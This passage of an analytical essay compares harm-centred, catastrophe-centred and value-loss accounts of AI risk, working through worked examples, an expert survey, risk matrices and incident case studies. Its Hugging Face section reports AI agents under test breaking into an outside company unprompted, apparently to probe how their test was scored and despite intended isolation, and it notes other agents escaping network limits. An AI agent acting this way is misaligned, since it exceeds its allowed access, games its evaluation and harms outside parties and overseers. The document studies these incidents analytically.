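Political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that competition might lead countries and companies to give up what they value, even without a disaster. People who study AI races often warn that rivals will cut corners on safety. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe (2020) extends this warning to any value that a competitor can uphold only by giving up some performance, and calls the result "value erosion". He suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies.

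Consider two competing news sites whose owners both want to keep the reporters who check facts. AI could replace these reporters. Here is one site's annual profit, in invented figures, and the other site faces the same choice:

| | The rival keeps its reporters | The rival replaces its reporters |
|---|---|---|
| The site keeps its reporters | €5 million | €1 million |
| The site replaces its reporters | €7 million | €3 million |

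Each owner would give up €1 million a year to keep the reporters. But replacing them brings in €2 million more whatever the rival does, so both owners replace them. Each then earns €3 million instead of €5 million and has no fact-checkers, which neither owner wanted. A more principled owner might keep the reporters and earn only €1 million. If a site needs €2 million to survive, that owner goes out of business, and the readers move to a site whose owner cares less. Dafoe describes this kind of selection among whole groups in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation: once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

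Dafoe calls such dangers "structural" to distinguish them from misuse and accidents. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, but it is hard to name anyone whose better behaviour would have prevented either.

Competition need not destroy everything people care about. If enough readers paid extra for checked news, keeping the reporters would be more profitable, and competition would protect them. Dafoe (2022) also finds a limit to the risk that two rational states would accept in a simple model of a race for powerful AI. If a leader thought the gap between winning and the present was as large as the gap between the present and nuclear war, that leader would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. That limit is alarming, and Dafoe expects real races to be worse, because leaders misjudge unfamiliar risks and each side tends to think it is the more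 careful one.

### Telling a loss from ordinary change

All three arguments assume that someone can say what a society values. Dafoe (2022) shows how difficult this is with the example of social media in the United States, where some people worry most about censorship and others about false news. They disagree about what good moderation would be, so a risk manager can't simply record "healthy public debate" as the thing to protect.

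Kulveit and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking whether systems give people what they want and setting aside whether this is just. But they acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. If AI-made culture taught people to want less say in how they live, a survey of their wishes might show no loss.

A more modest aim is to protect people's ability to change course and leave the choice of values to them. This makes it easier to distinguish a loss from ordinary change. Calculators made most people worse at mental arithmetic, but anyone who wants to can still learn it. A change is more like a loss if people could not refuse it, did not know what they were giving up, or can no longer get it back. Prosperity alone doesn't show whether there has been a loss. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing more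 than ever, although their cultures have little influence within modern states.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of lost influence but do not measure them. Most of these indicators could also change for reasons unrelated to disempowerment.

| What to measure | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income, and AI's share as a separate figure | Trade, monopolies and weaker unions can also reduce workers' share |
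| The proportion of major company decisions that AI makes | A manager may formally approve whatever the AI recommends |
| The proportion of popular content that people create, and how common close relationships with AI are | People may prefer AI content or company and be no worse off |
| The complexity of laws, and the use of AI in courts, policymaking and policing | Laws can become more complex without AI |

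Loss of skill is easier to test. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop. It also covered only one skill over a few months, so it does not show that a society could lose control of its future.

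The most convincing evidence would come from failed attempts to stop using AI. If a government tried to take AI out of its tax office and found that nobody there could still do the work, it would have lost control in a way that surveys of trust could not show. If governments could stop using AI when they tried, that would count against the theory.

### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that moves towards disaster without resisting. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won rules on its use. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with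 the European Union, for example, better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

He adds that fear of advanced AI could change history before such AI exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people respond to what they expect from AI strongly enough to redirect its development. If people expect to be disempowered, their response could prevent it.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios contain little politics, but he goes too far in claiming that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution at some length. They argue that AI would weaken these checks, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt has a chance only while soldiers can refuse to shoot. On this view, the Hollywood writers won because studios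 still needed them, so their success is weak evidence of what workers could achieve once AI can replace them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would organise before they lost their leverage, and neither side estimates how likely that is.

National differences may not help as much as Jedlička hopes either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Jedlička accepts that resistance can also fail or turn violent, and that there is no guarantee societies will correct themselves this time as they often have before. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

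### Managing a slow loss

Testing a model before release will not detect a decline in trust that builds up over years from many products. Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Chin recommends STPA for risks that arise from feedback and interaction. Most of this work would have to happen outside the companies that build the leading models, where Chin notes that risk management is less mature.

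Assessing AI's impact on a whole sector can reveal losses that assessments of single products miss. Imagine that 100 hospitals each buy AI to read X-rays and start taking on one trainee radiologist a year instead of three. Each hospital finds this acceptable because it can hire experienced staff from elsewhere. But the country now trains 100 radiologists a year, down from 300, and in twenty years it may have too few to check the AI's readings. A health ministry could count the trainees, test how well doctors read images unaided, and pay hospitals to keep a minimum number of training places.

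Kulveit and colleagues also suggest broader policies. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax revenue from AI to support people and subsidise their work in key sectors. They could also make democratic procedures faster and more representative. The authors expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. The authors also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

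Rules on competition are the most direct answer to Dafoe's argument, since both news sites would gain from a rule that made each keep its reporters. The difficulty is finding an authority that covers all the competitors. A national regulator can bind two news sites in the same country, but no authority stands above rival great powers. They would need a treaty, and Dafoe (2022) identifies a basic obstacle: each side must reveal enough about its AI to reassure the other without endangering its own security.

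## How does each account measure and rank risks?

Companies and regulators have to rank AI risks because they can't address them all at once. A common measure is expected loss, which *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) adopts as its definition of AI risk. People who disagree about which AI risks matter most can all use this measure, because the losses can be lost wages, deaths or a company's costs.

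### One firm, three risks

In this invented example, a firm worth $500 million faces three risks from its use of AI:

- **Risk A, the hiring tool.** It wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or ethnic origin. Each loses $10,000 in earnings, and the firm pays $2 million a year in compensation to those who complain.
- **Risk B, the disaster.** Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the firm's AI contributes to an event that kills a million people.
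- **Risk C, the project.** Each year there is a 20% chance that an AI project fails and the firm loses $50 million.

We value a life at $10 million so that we can compare deaths with money. American agencies use similar figures when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

| Risk | Expected loss to society per year | Expected loss to the firm per year |
|---|---|---|
| A, hiring tool | 2,000 × $10,000 = $20 million | $2 million |
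| B, disaster | 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1 billion | 1/10,000 × $500 million = $50,000 |
| C, project | 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million | 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million |

For society, the disaster is by far the largest risk, followed by the hiring tool and then the project, but for the firm the order is reversed. The compensation doesn't change society's loss from the hiring tool, because it only moves money from the firm to the applicants.

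A rule against breaching people's rights ranks the hiring tool first. The firm knows the tool discriminates against 2,000 people every year, while the disaster will almost certainly not happen this year and the project breaches nobody's rights.

The million people also have a right to life, and the disaster kills 100 people a year on average. But if everyone in the world is equally exposed, each person's annual risk of dying this way is about 1 in 80 million, so someone who compares individual complaints will find the rejected applicant's much stronger. Someone who also considers how grave a violation is and how many people it affects, as the UN's guidance for companies does, could still put the disaster first.

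The $20 million figure for the hiring tool also depends on the account. An economist might point out that other people got the jobs, so society as a whole lost much less. On the harm-centred account, the full $20 million counts because one applicant's gain doesn't cancel the wrong to another.

### The limit on a firm's loss

The disaster would cost society $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. The firm can't lose more than the $500 million it is worth, so it would bear at most 1/20,000 of the damage. If it considered only its own expected loss, it would spend no more than $50,000 a year to remove a risk with an expected cost to society of $1 billion a year.

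A higher probability of disaster wouldn't change the firm's ranking much. The disaster would rank above the hiring tool only at 0.4% a year, and above the project only at 2%. At 2%, society's expected loss would be $200 billion a year.

A firm worth $500 billion would have an expected loss of $50 million from the disaster if courts made it pay everything it had. It would rank the disaster first but still count only a twentieth of the damage. Liability law can therefore correct a firm's incentives for the hiring tool but not for the disaster, since no court can collect $10 trillion from either firm. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy's limit. A government has to require precautions in advance for harm on this scale.

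### When nobody knows the probability

The disaster and the hiring tool cost society the same if

p × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $20 million

which gives p = 0.000002, or 2 in a million. This is a fiftieth of the 1 in 10,000 we assumed. Below 1 in a million, the disaster would rank last, behind the project.

Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event precisely enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 a year from 2 in a million. Experience would hardly help the firm decide which figure is right, because a century without the disaster is almost equally likely under both, at about 99% for the first and about 99.98% for the second.

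One response is to average over the possibilities. Suppose the firm's analysts think the probability is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The disaster then ranks above the hiring tool if they give the higher figure more than about a 2% chance of being right. This is a good reason not to dismiss the disaster, but it applies to almost any poorly understood disaster, as does Bostrom's warning about very low estimates.

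The firm could instead compare what its money would achieve. Suppose that spending $1 million a year on the hiring tool would halve wrongful rejections, saving applicants $10 million. Spending the same sum on security would cut the probability of the disaster by a tenth. That saves an expected $100 million if the probability is 1 in 10,000, but only $100,000 if it is 1 in 10 million. Fixing the hiring tool is worthwhile on either estimate. Security is the better use of the first $1 million if the probability is above 1 in 100,000, and it is still worth its cost down to 1 in a million. So the firm only needs to estimate the probability well enough to tell which of these ranges it falls in.

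### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The survey ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 types of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks described in published work.

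For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A table defined these levels for ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and harm to human rights, democratic norms and privacy. An outcome was catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. This threshold for deaths is about 20,000 times the one in California law.

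The experts gave their estimates for 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but take no additional measures against AI risks. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if no new measures are taken. With pragmatic measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The table shows some of the largest reductions.

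| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Combining these figures into an overall chance of catastrophe would be wrong, because the risks aren't independent and some overlap. For example, an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. Treating 18 risks with a 10% chance each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

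The study also identifies a group of serious risks more reliably than it ranks the risks within that group. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale, and the uncertainty ranges for their chances of causing catastrophe overlap.

The experts' answers about responsibility fit the example of the firm that can lose only what it is worth. They considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for preventing nearly all the risks. They usually rated those developers moderately to highly vulnerable, but rated users and the affected public highly to extremely vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers who bear only part of the harm, and who fall behind rivals if they slow down, have weak reasons to act on their own.

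### Severity and concern

The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and their choices did not always match the severity ratings. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%). Both also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern and only 20th for severity.

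Saeri and colleagues suggest that the study's design may explain part of the gap. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about professionally, but everyone could choose from all 24 when naming their concerns. A person who doesn't study overreliance may know it mostly from alarming news stories. The researchers also suggest that experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't capture.

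The scale itself gives some support to the second explanation. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence, reduced autonomy and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm covers these directly. An expert who feared that people would stop thinking for themselves had no obvious place to record that as severe. This fits the view that the value-loss account includes things that a list of harms leaves out, though the study can't show how much of the gap this omission explains.

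### Deaths, money and democracy on one scale

The researchers used the same five levels for ten kinds of harm, so they had to decide how many deaths belong on the same level as a given financial loss. They adapted existing scales and tested the result with six experts. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths and financial losses on the same level don't match. The table treats all casualties as deaths.

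| Level | Deaths | Value of those deaths | Financial loss on the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $10 million to $990 million | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | 100 to 1 million | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $10 trillion | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

An outcome is rated catastrophic if it causes at least $100 billion in damage or at least 1 million deaths. At $10 million per death, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is 100 times lower than the threshold for deaths. An outcome that kills 10,000 people, or even 900,000, is rated only severe on the basis of deaths.

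This makes the headline result hard to interpret. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of what the American economy produces in a year, so AI-assisted fraud or badly managed layoffs might cause it without killing anyone. A 10% chance of such a loss would be ordinary bad news, while the same chance of a million deaths within five years would be an emergency. The experts gave one set of percentages for all ten kinds of harm, so readers can't tell from the numbers which of these they meant.

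A higher financial threshold would bring money into line with deaths, but it wouldn't settle how other harms compare with them. The catastrophic level also includes "authoritarian lock-in", an irreversible loss of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Market prices and accident records can't be used to work out the equivalent number of deaths. They also note that the financial scale omits losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because they raised the lower limit for catastrophe after the pilot test. Some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already exceeded the old limit of $10 billion a year.

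Averages on such a scale can mislead as well, because they treat every step as the same size. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a substantial loss (level 3). Another has a 50% chance of a negligible loss (level 1) and a 50% chance of a catastrophic one (level 5). Both average 3, but the expected loss is at most $100 million for the first and at least $50 billion for the second.

Some researchers avoid this problem by not measuring how far apart levels of severity are. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes ranking harms only by order, for instance as minor, moderate or severe, because the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm may have no meaningful size. This reflects people's judgments more accurately when they can agree that one harm is worse than another but not by how much. However, nobody can then multiply severity by probability. The firm could use such a ranking to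 place a million deaths above 2,000 wrongful rejections, but not to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of the deaths is worse than the certainty of the rejections.

### How far to trust the estimates

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. But specialists may not be good at assigning probabilities. Earlier research on long-range forecasts found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, do. People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and only 20% of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track took part.

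Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for AI catastrophes by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. One of those tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, so the lower figures don't show that the Delphi experts were wrong. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that could be the difference between a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance.

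The averages can also hide disagreement, which was greatest over catastrophic outcomes. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 60%, the average is 6.9%, which none of them believes. The number of experts per risk also varied, from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

Asking experts in several rounds helps clear up misunderstandings, but it can't supply missing evidence. They can check their views on fraud against records of past fraud, but for the centralisation of power or an AI that pursues its own goals, they rely mostly on each other's arguments.

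MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is hard to dispute if the estimates are even roughly right and the catastrophe is a million deaths. But the survey did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost, so it can help a government decide what to investigate first but is much less useful for deciding what to spend money on.

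### Risk matrices

Most organisations use a risk matrix rather than a survey of hundreds of experts. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and each risk is given a cell. Colours or scores show which cells need attention first. The British government's National Risk Register is a well-known example. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) studied a version with likelihood classes of under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%.

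These classes are too coarse for the disaster in our example. Probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in a million both fall into the lowest class, so the firm can't see the difference that determines whether the disaster or the hiring tool is the greater risk to society. For an event that kills a million people, expected losses within that one cell range from almost nothing to $20 billion a year.

Some organisations also number the classes and multiply them. Here is the result for the three risks if we combine the British likelihood classes with the severity levels from the Delphi study, using money for the hiring tool and the project and deaths for the disaster:

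| Risk | Likelihood class | Severity level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hiring tool | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| C, project | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| B, disaster | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The disaster ranks last, although its expected loss to society is 50 times the hiring tool's. The class numbers rise in even steps from 1 to 5, but the losses they represent differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so multiplying the class numbers doesn't approximate multiplying the quantities.

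Cox (2008) analyses such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more severe risks are less frequent, matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, with frequent small harms and rare disasters.

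AI companies use similar scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one provider that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. The reviewers complain that the provider doesn't explain how it arrives at the inputs and has no method for working out how a hazard would lead to harm. Without those explanations, an outsider can't check a score of 48 any better than a rating of "high", even though the number looks more exact.

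Better labels help people read a matrix. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants, who answered questions about flood risks from either a matrix or a short text. Matrices weren't always better than text, but people understood them better when the labels rose as the real values did (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) instead of in even steps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Clearer labels still can't show a difference between risks that fall in the same class. To show that difference, the firm would need several more classes below 0.2%, and some evidence for choosing between them.

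Matrices are still useful. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's criticism on a case of contaminated blood and say that matrices can promote discussion that separates high risks from low ones. A hospital or a small company can fill one in during an afternoon and find out that its managers disagree about what could go wrong. It is safer to analyse rare disasters separately from the matrix.

### Quantified risk models

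A quantified model calculates risk instead of assigning it to a cell in a risk matrix. Touzet and colleagues describe two parts that depend on each other: scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm, and estimates of how likely each step is and how much damage results.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach. It starts with the risk without AI, then uses AI systems' test results and estimates from human experts and language models to work out how much AI adds. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines the steps, and repeated random sampling shows how uncertain the total is.

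With invented figures for one type of attack, suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The baseline loss is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million a year

If AI lets each group attempt 20 attacks and raises the success rate to 6%, the loss becomes $240 million. Most of the increase comes from the doubled number of attacks, and little from their quality. A defender could use this to decide between blocking mass emails and training staff to recognise clever ones. A matrix would show only whether the risk had moved up a class.

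This works best where there are records to set the baseline. Rare events need a different approach, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes one from nuclear power and aerospace. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a sequence of events, such as the failures that would damage a reactor's core, and estimates the probability of each. Engineers can then use records of how often pumps and valves fail to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened.

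Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can a system of pumps and valves, and that the model may fail in ways that no diagram includes. They therefore recommend estimating risk in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

A probability band is enough for some decisions. If analysts put the chance of the disaster between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, its expected loss is between $100 million and $1 billion a year, so it ranks above the hiring tool, at $20 million, anywhere in the band. If they put the chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is between $10 million and $100 million a year. The hiring tool's loss falls inside that range, so the firm can't rank the two by expected loss.

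Even a wide range of probability estimates can be wrong if it ignores how the steps depend on each other. Suppose a disaster requires four safeguards to fail, each with a probability of 10%. If the failures are independent, the chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But a skilled attacker who defeats one safeguard may also defeat others. If each of the other three fails half the time once the first has failed, the chance of all four is 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%. That is 125 times higher, even though the first safeguard is still only 10% likely to fail. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

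The tools for measuring risk are still incomplete, as biological weapons show. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to turn expected harm into a minimum safety threshold for three AI companies, but could not yet set a clear one for biological risk, partly because no suitable test exists. Such a test would have to cover the whole process of making a weapon, be trusted by researchers, and be hard enough that leading models don't already get top marks. There are also no expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects severity scales and probabilistic assessments to become common, but doesn't recommend relying on any single framework.

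Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries with long experience of dangerous technology (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Our firm could likewise decide never to connect its AI to laboratory equipment that could make a pathogen, whatever the estimated risk. It then wouldn't need to know whether the probability of disaster by that route was 1 in 10,000 or 2 in a million. Rules about what a system can access are easier to enforce than rules about how it will behave, because engineers can check a connection but can't yet prove that a large AI model will never take a particular action.

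## How do the three accounts read the same incident?

Once an incident has happened, nobody has to estimate its probability, but people can still disagree about who lost what, how serious the loss is and what it indicates about the future. Three recent cases illustrate these disagreements. Sexualised images of real people are an obvious example for the harm-centred account, a break-in by AI agents for the catastrophe-centred account, and a consultancy's refund for the value-loss account.

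### Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which has an account on his social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. In the New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) count more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

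The newspaper used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found that 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children. Scaled up, this gives about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. Because the last figure is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

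Neither estimate shows how many adults had consented. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the prompts, the original photographs or consent. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless calls all three million non-consensual. The number of adults who did not consent is unknown, though many women complained publicly. Consent is irrelevant for the images of children.

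On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. A week later it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual images, according to Conger and colleagues, though the company restricted these too after talks with Ofcom, the British media regulator. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after the restrictions, even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

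Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists possible fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content but still had made no findings. The Commission's case was also undecided in early December, when the EU's ban on such image tools had just taken effect.

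On the harm-centred account, the people in the images lost privacy, dignity and control over how others see them. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote under a picture of herself. Each image is a serious wrong, whether there are a thousand or three million. The next steps are to remove the images, help and compensate the victims, and find out why nobody prevented this.

Part of the answer may be that X never assessed the risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as gender-based violence and the spread of illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may also have had to submit a special risk assessment before it added Grok's functions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services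 Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. One of them classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission agrees with her that X's duty covered Grok, the law already required the right precaution and X failed to take it.

The harm-centred account still misses some losses here. A woman who stops posting photographs because of what happened to others has lost something, but there is no image of her to count. The laws based on this account also have gaps. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots only partly.

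The owner's losses are quite different. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public in 2026. In a draft of its filing, SpaceX warned that inquiries into the images could bring lawsuits, liability and "loss of access to certain markets", according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that in the public version of 20 May, SpaceX named Grok's "Spicy" image mode as a regulatory and reputational risk.

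In August SpaceX recorded $354 million for probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That figure covers the whole company, so the share for Grok is unknown. Even if all of it concerned Grok, it would equal about a week of SpaceX's profit, which was $4.4 billion for the three months to September, according to AP's *Elon Musk's SpaceX reports a profit*.

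On 6 January, X's head of product said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. A manager who follows ISO 31000 could count that traffic as a gain, but someone who starts from harm to people would not let it offset the harm.

On the value-loss account, the incident could weaken women's part in public life and society's trust in photographs. A study by the research group AI Forensics, summarised in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political. The study's author saw no apparent safeguard against using the tool for propaganda. If women leave politics because anyone can publish fake images of them undressed, voters lose candidates, but neither Ofcom nor SpaceX would have a reason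 to record that loss.

On the catastrophe-centred account, the case itself hardly matters, because it falls below every threshold for deaths or damage in the laws and company policies that set one. It is still relevant as evidence about xAI, which also trains highly capable general-purpose models. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. A company that releases an image editor without preparing for its most obvious misuse may be equally careless with a model that can help attackers. This suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, since different staff may handle the two kinds of risk. It would be sensible to ask for outsiders to check xAI's other safeguards, though this would not help the women and children in the pictures.

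### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

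METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI contained the agents, paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Hugging Face survived the incident, and Nvidia confirmed that month that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion.

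On the harm-centred account, this was a fairly ordinary security breach, except that AI agents carried it out. Hugging Face lost control over who was inside its systems, and its users had reason to worry about what they stored there. Under the draft European standard on AI risk, the break-in might not count as harm if it damaged only property, but it would if the agents read any of the users' private data. The next steps are to establish what the agents reached, tell the people affected and make OpenAI pay for the damage. The case would then be closed, even if the same failure could later put a hospital's systems at risk.

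On the catastrophe-centred account, how the attack happened matters much more than the damage it did. Chin's 2025 pathway to an AI-enabled cyberattack mentions agents acting without human involvement only as a theoretical possibility. In this incident, a large group of agents attacked a real organisation that nobody had told them to attack, and their developer identified them only after the victim had gone public. People who worry about loss of control had predicted events of this kind.

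A single event can change a reasonable estimate a great deal. Suppose that before July an analyst was 90% confident that a company's safeguards were good, which would mean a 1% chance of an escape each year. The analyst gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that they were poor, with a 50% chance each year. After one escape,

P(poor | escape) = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

so the analyst should now be about 85% confident that the safeguards are poor. The estimated chance of an escape in the next year rises from 5.9% to about 43%, or roughly sevenfold, if the company changes nothing. The estimated risk of a disaster that begins with an escape rises by the same factor. But the calculation can't show how often an escape leads to disaster, and that is the number people disagree about most.

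Some facts make the event less alarming. The test called for hacking, which agents doing office work might never attempt. OpenAI also regained control and tightened its safeguards, which should lower the estimate of risk further. But Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported. A fault in one company's test is therefore no longer enough to explain these incidents. The later cases are evidence that leading companies have trouble containing their most capable agents, but not that those agents would cause mass deaths if they got out.

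The incident hurt OpenAI's business mostly through delay, but also through legal trouble and the cost of new safeguards. Society lost some confidence that companies can test dangerous systems without endangering anyone else. These losses are real, but they grew with publicity. If an escape had harmed no outsider and never reached the press, OpenAI would have lost very little, even though the escape would have revealed the same weakness.

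### How much a warning sign should count

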